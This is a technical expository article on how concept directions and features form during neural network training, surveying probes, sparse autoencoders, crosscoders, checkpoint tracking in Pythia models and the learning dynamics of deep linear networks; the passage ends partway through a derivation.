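# How concept directions form while a neural network trains, and how to detect when they appear

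## Concept directions and the quantities used to track them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training sets through repeated small corrections. The network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output, and these numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. In a trained network, the points for inputs that share a property often lie to one side of the points for inputs that lack it, across many kinds of input. A direction that separates inputs in this way is called a concept direction.

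Most of these directions form during training, and researchers can date their formation in two ways. Retrospective dating assigns a time afterwards, using labels, later copies of the network or knowledge of how the network turned out. Live detection identifies the change while training is still running, using only the data available up to that step and a rule fixed beforehand. Live detection is much harder, and Fuming Yang (2026) points out in *Feature Lottery?* that researchers usually notice the change only after it has happened.

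### Activations, loss and checkpoints

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each number. Layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, produces 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so its activations are points in a 768-dimensional space. In a language model, a final matrix called the readout turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token.

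Training repeats a short cycle called a training step. The network processes a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and each weight changes slightly to lower the loss. Engineers periodically save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, and anyone can later run new inputs through it. Because the loss averages over all the examples, a concept that matters to only a few of them can form without changing the loss much, so it is useful to look at activations as well.

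### What makes a direction a concept

Suppose a network sees squares and circles, some red and some blue, and one of its layers produces just two numbers. The average activations are these:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Square | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Circle | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) |

Going from circle to square adds 4 to the first number, whatever the colour, and going from blue to red adds 2 to the second, whatever the shape. The layer therefore has a shape direction and a colour direction. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) use the same two properties in *How are linear representations learned?* They measure the shape direction once among red items and once among blue ones, then compare the two by the angle between them. In this example, the angle is zero.

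If we swap the two blue entries, blue squares sit at (−2, −1) and blue circles at (2, −1). The shapes are as far apart within each colour as before, but a rule fitted to the red items would now label every blue square a circle and every blue circle a square. So the layer has no shape direction, even though it holds full information about shape. A direction should be called a concept direction only if the separation carries over from one context to another.

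A concept direction should also affect what the network computes. If someone adds 4 to the first number of a red circle's activation and the later layers then process the item as a red square, the direction contributes to the computation. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a well-known formal version with three conditions: all the pairs that differ in a concept share one subspace, a linear classifier can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. A suitable inner product unifies these conditions mathematically. That result covers only a network's last layer, but researchers often rely on it for intermediate layers.

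Some concepts are not directions. The survey lists language models that place the days of the week around a circle, and others that place numbers on a spiral. Results also depend on which property researchers test for. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Anyone trying to find when the concept "black piece" formed in that network would have concluded that it barely formed.

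### Probes, dictionaries and covariance

The linear classifiers in the Othello work are linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the toy layer, coefficients of 1 and 0 with a threshold of 0 separate the shapes perfectly. Fitting the coefficients requires labelled examples. Probes are limited to weighted sums because the next layer also begins with weighted sums, so it could pick up any information that a linear probe can. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) makes the same argument about brains, with a downstream neuron in place of the next layer, but acknowledges that a linear decoder can miss information in a more complex format.

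A probe may well read colour from a network that has learned nothing, because red and blue images already differ in their raw pixels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to a growing body of such cases, in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A probe's accuracy at step 5,000 is therefore little evidence of when a direction formed until it is compared with the accuracy at step 0.

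A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. It is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is how strongly that direction is active on this input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a penalty or a hard limit keeps most of the f's at zero. One dictionary that Yang fitted to Pythia's sixth layer has 2,048 entries, of which 64 are active on each token. A dictionary feature is an entry together with its direction and the inputs that activate it. People name features afterwards by looking at those inputs. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing its strength steered the model's text towards the bridge.

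The covariance matrix of the activations is simpler than either tool. It records how much each number varies over many inputs and how each pair varies together. Its eigenvectors are the axes along which the activations spread, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. Suppose the four kinds of item in the original toy layer are equally common, and individual items scatter around the average for their kind with a variance of 0.25 in each number. The largest eigenvalue is then 4.25, the variance along the shape axis, and the variance along the colour axis is 1.25.

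That calculation uses no labels, which makes the largest eigenvalue attractive for monitoring during training. Yang proposes an alarm based on it, using a threshold called the critical precision. But the axis with the most variance does not necessarily correspond to a concept. In Pythia's sixth layer, the largest eigenvalue is about 380 times the average, so one of the 768 axes carries roughly half the variance.

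### NC1

With labels, one can ask how tightly each class clusters. NC1 is the usual measure. It comes from research on neural collapse, a pattern late in the training of classifiers in which the activations of each class shrink towards their class average. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, define it as

NC1 = (1/K) · Tr[Σ_W Σ_B†]

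where K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of activations around their own class averages, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix division that leaves out directions in which the class averages do not differ. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries. In words, NC1 is the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, and it falls as classes separate.

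In the toy layer, NC1 is about 0.03 (0.25/4 divided by 2) with shape labels and about 0.13 (0.25/1 divided by 2) with colour labels, even though the activations are the same. NC1 depends on both the activations and the labels, so it cannot be computed without labels.

NC1 also has no natural cut-off. Zhao and colleagues trained an image classifier with six different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. NC1 fell by more than 95% under all six and levelled off between 0.04 and 0.30. Yet they say the run with AdamW, one of the most common optimisers, did not reach collapse, because other measures of the same geometry stayed high or grew. Any date based on NC1 therefore depends on the choice of threshold. Yang adds that values from different layers and normalisations are not comparable, so a threshold from one experiment will not transfer to the next.

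### Weight decay and grokking

Weight decay steadily shrinks a network's weights during training. In its simplest form, every step multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ) before applying the update from the loss, where η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight therefore shrinks toward zero unless updates from the loss keep offsetting the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight that received no such updates would halve about every 700 steps.

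The rule matters here mainly because of grokking, in which a network reaches a small training loss but still has a large error on unseen examples, then improves sharply after much more training (*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, 2026). Researchers at OpenAI reported it in January 2022, after networks were accidentally left training for much longer than usual (Quanta Magazine, 2024). The standard test task is arithmetic modulo a prime number, where a network is trained on some of the possible sums and has to complete the rest.

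The strength of weight decay can change the delay before grokking several-fold. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths. Grokking came after about 12,700 steps on average at λ = 0.1 and about 2,100 at λ = 1. No run grokked at λ = 0.01 or below. Too much decay also hindered grokking, with three of ten runs grokking at λ = 2 and none at λ = 5. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which the delay persists without weight decay, so weight decay is best treated as a way to adjust the delay rather than as part of the definition of grokking.

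### Three meanings of "emerge"

When a paper reports that a concept emerged at some training step, "emerged" may mean that the concept became readable, that the network began to use it, or that it became visible in the network's behaviour.

A concept is readable once a probe can recover it from the network's activations in new contexts, and can do so better than from the untrained network. The model may not use a readable concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that encode linguistic properties their training task never required, and evidence that a probe's accuracy may not track how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. *Use and usability* (2026) questions whether well-formatted information counts as a representation at all when no other part of the system receives it.

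Showing that a network uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes one method, amnesic probing, which removes that information and measures how the output changes. A large change is good evidence of use, but a small one is harder to interpret because later parts of a network can partly compensate for damage to earlier parts, as Hu and colleagues note.

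A concept can take even longer to show up in a network's behaviour. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) studies image generators that had to combine properties in ways absent from their training data. At a stage when ordinary prompts still failed, adding or subtracting the component that represents a concept such as "blue" already produced the right images. The network had the capability but had not yet connected ordinary prompts to it.

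One would expect a property to become readable first, then used, then visible, but this order is not guaranteed. For example, a network could use a property stored in a curved format that no linear probe can read.

Each kind of emergence can be gradual or abrupt, which affects how precisely it can be dated. If a probe's accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 100% over 10,000 steps, a threshold of 70% dates the concept to step 4,000 and a threshold of 90% dates it to step 8,000, and neither is wrong. If the whole rise takes 100 steps, almost any threshold gives about the same date. A gradual change can look abrupt if it happens between two widely spaced checkpoints. It can also look abrupt when measured by accuracy, which depends only on which side of a boundary each input falls on and so can jump while the distance between the groups grows steadily.

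### Neurons or fitted directions

Researchers also disagree about which unit to follow through training. A neuron is one hidden unit in a layer's MLP, the block that computes weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function and computes weighted sums again. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by how active the neuron is, so neurons have directions too. Some researchers think these directions are the meaningful ones, while others think better ones have to be fitted.

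The case for fitting a dictionary began with neurons that responded to unrelated things. A famous one in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. If that is right, single neurons are the wrong units to study, and one should fit a dictionary first. Anthropic (2025) described its method in that order, first identifying the features and then working out how they interact.

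Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped find the original examples, blames weak tools and faults in the early image networks. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treat each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on the threshold for what counts as one thing.

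Three other papers support this conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised the loss by only 2.9%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

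*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the research group inneratom-ai (2026), extended the test of Tigges and colleagues to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number they needed on each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. This does not refute Cammarata, because a large model might have many more neurons with one job each. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

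A concept may depend on many neurons even if each neuron has only one job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved are mostly interpretable. Someone who tracks a single neuron to date a concept may therefore learn when one contributor formed but miss the others.

Neurons have a large practical advantage. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is in the same place at every step, so nobody has to fit anything or match units between checkpoints. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this to compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. But what a neuron responds to may change over a whole training run. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain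 "iy". The neuron existed from step 0, so tracking it means dating changes in what it responds to.

Features from a fitted dictionary can track a concept that many neurons share, but they depend on the activations used and on the particular fit. If the dictionary is fitted to the finished network, any estimate of when a concept appeared uses knowledge of how training ended. If each checkpoint has its own dictionary, it is unclear which features correspond across checkpoints. Crosscoders, which are dictionaries fitted jointly to several checkpoints, are meant to solve this problem. The decomposition is also not unique. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that independently trained SAEs can learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces, which suggests that dating a subspace is safer than dating a single feature.

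Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. If a concept seems to appear in one neuron at step 3,000, a researcher can test this by removing that neuron and checking whether the rest of the layer already carried the concept at step 2,000.

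## Evidence from dictionaries fitted to training checkpoints

Early work on image networks followed single neurons through training. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on photographs of places. At several points during training, they labeled each neuron with the word from a fixed list that best described the images it responded to most. After the first of 40 passes through the data, the neurons responded to lines, patterns and textures, and detectors for objects and scenes appeared later. Neurons spread out over different concepts early in training and mostly kept those concepts afterwards. They did not spread out in this way in a run where the learning rate was so high that the network ended at 3% accuracy.

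This shows the order of events but only roughly when each one happened, because the main comparison uses snapshots after passes 1, 11 and 40. Many researchers who study language models fit dictionaries instead, and then have to match features between checkpoints.

### Why separate dictionaries do not line up

Two SAEs fitted to the same network can learn different features. Fitting a new SAE to every checkpoint is therefore not enough to detect new features, although it is the simplest approach, because a feature may be missing from the previous SAE even if the network already had it.

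Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features each to the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the directions that rebuild the activation. The features come in arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose used a matching algorithm that gives each feature a unique partner in the other SAE and maximizes the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. By this test, 42% of features were shared.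 In a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

If a researcher fitted both Pythia SAEs to the same checkpoint but thought they came from different training steps, this test would make it seem that 58% of the features had vanished and as many new ones had formed, even though the network had not changed.

Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the second SAE had no close counterpart to it. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary and rose when they trained the SAEs for longer, because an SAE's own features also take time to form.

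Fitting one SAE to the final checkpoint and applying it to all the earlier ones avoids the matching problem, but the final directions may not suit the earlier networks. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that, for dictionaries fitted to readout weights, the final dictionary failed on early checkpoints and separate dictionaries needed many more active entries.

### Continuing one dictionary through training

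Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, link the dictionaries through their starting weights. Their method, SAE-Track, works as follows:

1. Train an SAE from random weights on the activations of the first checkpoint.
2. Copy it, and train the copy briefly on the activations of the next checkpoint.
3. Repeat until the final checkpoint.

Feature 500 of each later SAE starts out as feature 500 of the previous one, so a feature can be tracked across SAEs by its number. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE needed 300 million training tokens, and each later one needed only 5 or 15 million.

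The justification is that activations move little in one training step. If the step size is η, the gradient's norm is at most G, and activations change at most L times as fast as the weights, then one step moves an activation by at most about ηLG. But checkpoints in the Pythia-410M run are up to 1,000 steps apart early on and up to 5,000 apart after step 23,000. The bound grows in proportion to the gap, so it does not guarantee that a feature keeps its identity from one checkpoint to the next. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some features merge or change their meaning. One feature responded at first to the word "firm" in any sense, as in "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end it responded only to companies.

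To measure how far a feature has formed, they take the 25 inputs that activate it most at the final checkpoint and run them through each earlier checkpoint. The progress measure at step t is

M(t) = S_top(t) − S_random(t)

where S_top is the average cosine similarity between the activations of those 25 inputs, and S_random is the same average for randomly chosen inputs. If the 25 inputs are no more alike than random ones, M is zero.

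For most features M rose smoothly, and Xu and colleagues describe three phases. At first, some features represent single tokens, such as "century", and much of the rest looks like noise. Then features for broader concepts form as related tokens group together. Finally, both kinds settle. The single-token features had a high M from the start, but this is not evidence of learning, because every occurrence of a token enters the network as the same vector and even random weights tend to give those occurrences similar activations.

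The version of M above compares activations directly, so a drifting SAE cannot produce a smooth rise by itself. Xu and colleagues also ran the chain backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall progression. But M stops working when all activations point in nearly the same direction. This happened early in the training of one small GPT-2 model, where S_random approached 1 and M fell to nearly zero for every feature.

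They also found that a feature's direction often kept moving after its meaning had stabilised, so knowing when the meaning stabilised is not enough to tell when the direction did.

Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a real-time method. The SAEs can train alongside the network, but the progress measure can only be computed after training, because the 25 inputs aren't known until then.

### One code for many checkpoints

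A crosscoder handles all the checkpoints at once. It runs each token through every checkpoint, combines the resulting activations into a single list of feature activities f, and rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from that list:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Here x_c is the activation at checkpoint c, x̂_c is its reconstruction, and E_c and D_c are that checkpoint's encoder and decoder. The b terms are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

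Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_i^c‖

where d_i^c is the direction of feature i in the decoder for checkpoint c, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction at every checkpoint. The second charges for each active feature in proportion to the length of its direction. If feature i does not help to rebuild checkpoint c, the crosscoder lowers its loss by shrinking d_i^c towards zero. The length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. For two checkpoints, researchers often use the relative decoder norm:

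RelDec_i = ‖d_i^2‖ / (‖d_i^1‖ + ‖d_i^2‖)

If the lengths are 0.1 at the first checkpoint and 0.9 at the second, RelDec is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to the second. A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both.

Researchers can fit a crosscoder only after the late checkpoints exist, because the sum in the first formula includes them. Since all checkpoints share one code, the late ones can also activate a feature on a token that the early network did not distinguish from others.

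Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied the method to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including all 20 available from before step 10,000. They first tested whether decoder length tracks how readable a feature is at a given checkpoint. For each feature in a smaller crosscoder, they trained linear probes on each checkpoint's own activations to predict when the feature was active. Probe error fell as decoder length rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. Decoder length is therefore a reasonable proxy for readability, although the choice of features still depends on the crosscoder.

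Most features followed one of two courses. Some existed in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form mainly around step 1,000, and most of these persisted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Around step 1,000, the direction of a typical feature also turned by almost 90 degrees, and it rotated more slowly after that.

The loss falls quickly before step 1,000, even though few features are forming. Ge and colleagues found that during this period the network was learning how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. Features began to form in large numbers only after the loss approached the lowest value that these statistics allow.

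Simple features tended to appear before complex ones. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which detect that a phrase is repeating and help predict how it continues, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But when a language model rated 100 random features for complexity, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with when each feature peaked, so they accounted for about a tenth of the variation in peak time.

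### From word fragments to grammar

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured each feature's effect on a grammar task to find out which features a network uses. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models with about a billion parameters each. Each crosscoder has 16,384 features and uses activations from a middle layer at two or three checkpoints.

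Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints by looking for sudden changes in task accuracy and in how similar the activations were from one checkpoint to another. For Pythia-1B, they chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The last is step 143,000, so Pythia processes 2 million tokens per step, and the others fall at about steps 64, 500 and 2,000. In the task, the model sees the start of a sentence, such as "The octopi", and has to prefer "have" to "has". Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or about steps 64 to 2,000. This period includes the change that Ge and colleagues found near step 1,000 in other sizes of Pythia.

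To measure a feature's effect, take m as the log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the right word. The indirect effect, IE, is the amount by which m increases when the feature's activity is set to zero, so a positive IE means the feature was helping. Bayazit and colleagues estimate it from gradients rather than by removing thousands of features one at a time. They then compare checkpoints with the relative indirect effect:

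RelIE_i = |IE_i^2| / (|IE_i^1| + |IE_i^2|)

With three checkpoints, each gets its share of the total. These are some of the shares in Pythia-1B:

| The feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
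| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The features that mattered early mostly detected particular words and fragments, while those that mattered later more often detected grammatical categories. This shift continued between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, when accuracy hardly changed. In BLOOM, many early features worked in only one language. By the end of training, more of the important features worked in several languages, especially those in the Latin script. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese did dip slightly during training.

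These results show the order in which features form more reliably than when they form. A three-way crosscoder can only assign a feature to one or more of its three checkpoints. If a feature has no effect at 1 billion tokens and a large one at 4 billion, it could have formed at any time in between. Because Bayazit and colleagues picked checkpoints where behaviour changed, their results cannot show that features changed more then than at other times. The results also depend on people's interpretations of the features, though the annotators did not see the RelIE values.

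RelIE ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks shared. It is also a ratio, so a feature with a negligible effect at both checkpoints can still score 0.99. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by setting small effects to zero and annotating only the ten strongest features for each checkpoint.

They tested both measures by removing important features one by one and comparing the damage at two checkpoints. In Pythia, the relative damage had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with RelIE and 0.79 with RelDec. The test favours RelIE because they had selected the features by their indirect effect. Still, for one sentence type in the earliest pair of checkpoints, RelDec's correlation was only 0.32. So decoder length is a poor guide to when a network starts to use a feature, at least early in training.

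### Gradual growth or sudden thresholds

SAE-Track shows most features forming gradually, but *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports something closer to a series of thresholds. Sawmya and colleagues fitted an SAE to the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B, using exam questions from many academic subjects as inputs. The dictionary has 512 features, only one of which is active on each question. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers kept those whose labels accurately predicted when they were active. They then applied the SAE to 25 checkpoints and counted how many of the concepts appeared in each.

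Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 17.5 points between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points, before rising by 56 points between steps 30,000 and 40,000. By the end it was above 99%. Concepts from physics, mathematics and law showed some activity from the start, while those from history, biology and chemistry showed none until about step 10,000.

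Part of the difference comes from the spacing of these checkpoints. After step 10,000 they are 10,000 steps apart, so the largest jump could have been a steady climb over 7% of training. Both papers also plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, which makes a late change look more sudden than an early change of the same duration. On an axis from step 1 to step 143,000, the 9,000 steps between 1,000 and 10,000 take up about a fifth of the width, while the 10,000 steps between 30,000 and 40,000 take up about a fortieth.

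The choice of measure probably matters more. The progress measure averages similarities, and an average can register small changes. Sawmya and colleagues count features as active or inactive, so the count jumps if many features strengthen slowly and become active at about the same time. Their SAE also keeps the final directions fixed, but Ge and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that directions keep rotating. A concept could therefore be present at step 20,000 along a direction that the final dictionary misses. This explains the 32-point fall more easily than the idea that the network lost knowledge and then regained it. Sawmya and colleagues mention a reorganisation of the features as one possible cause.

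Their comparison of model sizes supports the same conclusion. They rotated the activations of smaller Pythia models to fit the 12B model as closely as possible, then applied the same SAE. The share of active concepts rose by 93 percentage points between the 160M and 410M models. But when they checked the rotation, they found that the match in local geometry also improves sharply from 410M onwards. The increase may therefore reflect the size at which a smaller model fits the 12B model's SAE, rather than the size at which it has the concepts.

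These objections leave open the possibility that some features form abruptly. Using one method on one network, Ge and colleagues found that some features formed gradually and others abruptly. After step 47,000, though, their checkpoints are nearly 14,000 steps apart, which is too far apart to tell how abrupt the late changes were.

A third way of tracking features supports an early burst of change. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) fitted separate SAEs to seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features by the tokens that activate them instead of by direction, and reported that features appeared about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

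That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gaps between checkpoints grow from 1,000 steps to 40,000. If differences between the fits produced the same number of false births in every comparison, the rate per step would still fall 40-fold from the shortest gap to the longest. Features matched across many consecutive checkpoints are more convincing, because random mismatches would usually break the sequence. Stecher and colleagues found 51 such features in Pythia-160M, 37 of which were present by step 1,000. Removing all 51 raised the loss by 0.90, while removing 49 similarly broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57. The uncertainty ranges for the two removals overlap in Pythia-160M but not in Pythia-410M.

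The tokens that activated a feature also settled well before its direction did. Training SAEs separately might exaggerate that gap, since separately trained SAEs can yield different directions even for the same checkpoint. But Xu and colleagues, who linked their SAEs across checkpoints, also found that directions kept moving after meanings had settled, so the gap is probably not just an artifact of how the SAEs were fitted.

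### How much depends on the dictionary

Linking dictionaries across checkpoints solves only half of the problem that Paulo and Belrose found. A crosscoder tracks the same feature from one checkpoint to the next, but a second crosscoder trained from different starting weights may not contain that feature. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders from three different sets of starting weights and found that all of them reconstructed the activations well, but this does not show that they learned the same features.

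Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that recur across fits carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns and, as in the evidence that Hu and colleagues cite, lie in subspaces that do recur. Broad trends, such as the change near step 1,000, are therefore less likely to depend on the fit.

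A dictionary's fit is also harder to judge at early checkpoints. A common test is to replace the network's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much the loss rises. In the three-way crosscoder for Pythia-1B, the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. Bayazit and colleagues note that a bad reconstruction adds little to the loss of a network that already predicts badly, so a small rise at an early checkpoint is weak evidence of a good fit. They also found features from early checkpoints harder to interpret. If a concept seems absent from an early checkpoint, the dictionary may have failed to capture it.

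*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) describes the most serious problem. Many language models produce a few enormous values in a handful of dimensions, and these can put almost all the variance on one axis (93% in the middle of Pythia-160M and 96% in Pythia-1.4B). Yang's figure for Pythia-160M was closer to half. The choice of text and tokens can matter a great deal, since leaving out the first token of each text cut the share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%.

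An SAE can reconstruct this axis with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. If the SAE limits only the number of active features, both solutions are equally good, and different fits tend to produce different sets of features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second fit, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In the Pythia models from 160M upwards, only 9–10% of the top 50 recurred. Across the whole dictionary, however, importance had a weak positive correlation with stability, so the apparent conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues is mainly limited to the very top of the ranking.

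The usual measure of reconstruction also becomes misleading. If one axis holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the fraction of the remaining variance that the SAE misses is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. For Pythia-160M that factor is 15, so an SAE that explains 99% of the total variance would miss about 15% of the variance off the main axis. Delisle and Tan studied finished models. If w changes during training, the same reported score would correspond to different off-axis errors at different checkpoints.

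Their results suggest which studies of training are most exposed. An SAE that penalises the size of its feature activities, as SAE-Track and the crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues do, is pushed towards features that point straight along the axis. With penalties of this kind, more than 96% of the top 50 recurred in the same Pythia models. But Stecher and colleagues and Sawmya and colleagues limit only the number of active features. The persistent features of Stecher and colleagues need particular care, because they were selected from the broadest features and the evidence for their importance comes from removing them. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that hardly grows once a feature is strongly active, so their crosscoders may have little protection.

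Delisle and Tan addressed the problem by removing the dominant axis before fitting the SAE, then adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of recurring top features to between 73% and 99.5%. A crosscoder would need the same correction at every checkpoint, with the axis estimated separately each time because its direction may change during training.

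## Why gradient descent aligns activations along shared directions

Even very simple networks learn in bursts, so a feature that appears abruptly need not be an artifact of the dictionary. The simplest examples are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by two or more weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but a deep linear network learns differently because its outputs depend on a product of weights.

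### Plateaus and sudden rises

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that learning in these networks goes through long plateaus followed by rapid improvements. The theory splits the correlation between inputs and correct outputs into modes, each linking one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. In data about living things, the difference between animals and plants gives a strong mode because it affects many properties at once, while the difference between two kinds of fish gives a weak one.

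If the initial weights are small, each mode grows independently of the others. For a network with two matrices, in suitable units of time,

da/dt = 2a(v − a)

where v is the strength of the mode in the data and a is how much of it the network has learned. Growth is slow at first because each matrix scales the other's gradient, and both start near zero. It speeds up as a increases and stops when a reaches v.

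Suppose two modes have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at a = 0.001. The strong mode reaches half its final value at time 1.0, and the weak one at time 3.5. The weak mode takes 2.2 units of time to climb from 10% to 90% of its final value. If the weak mode starts at 0.000001, it reaches the halfway point at time 6.9, but the climb still takes 2.2 units. Smaller initial weights therefore make learning look more sudden, because they lengthen the plateau without changing how long the rise takes.

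A network with a single weight matrix has no such plateau. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that each mode of this shallow network approaches its final value exponentially from the start. The strong ordering of modes by strength is also specific to deep networks, where a mode's learning time is roughly proportional to 1/v.

Progress continues during the plateau. While a is small, it grows by a nearly constant percentage per unit of time. In the example, after half the time it takes to reach half its final strength, the weak mode is at only 3% of its final strength. That is already 30 times its initial value, but too little to change the loss much. A measurement along the right pattern would show this growth well before the loss did, but it is hard to know which pattern to measure.

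*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) reports that Saxe and colleagues also found similar curves in nonlinear networks. But a mode describes how inputs relate to outputs, so a network that learns one won't necessarily have a direction that carries over between contexts.

### Signal and interaction

Yang and colleagues (William Yang, not the Fuming Yang who proposed the covariance-based alarm) study how directions come to carry over. Let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Any four average activations then have the form

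average(s, c) = f₀ + s·f_S + c·f_C + s·c·f_SC

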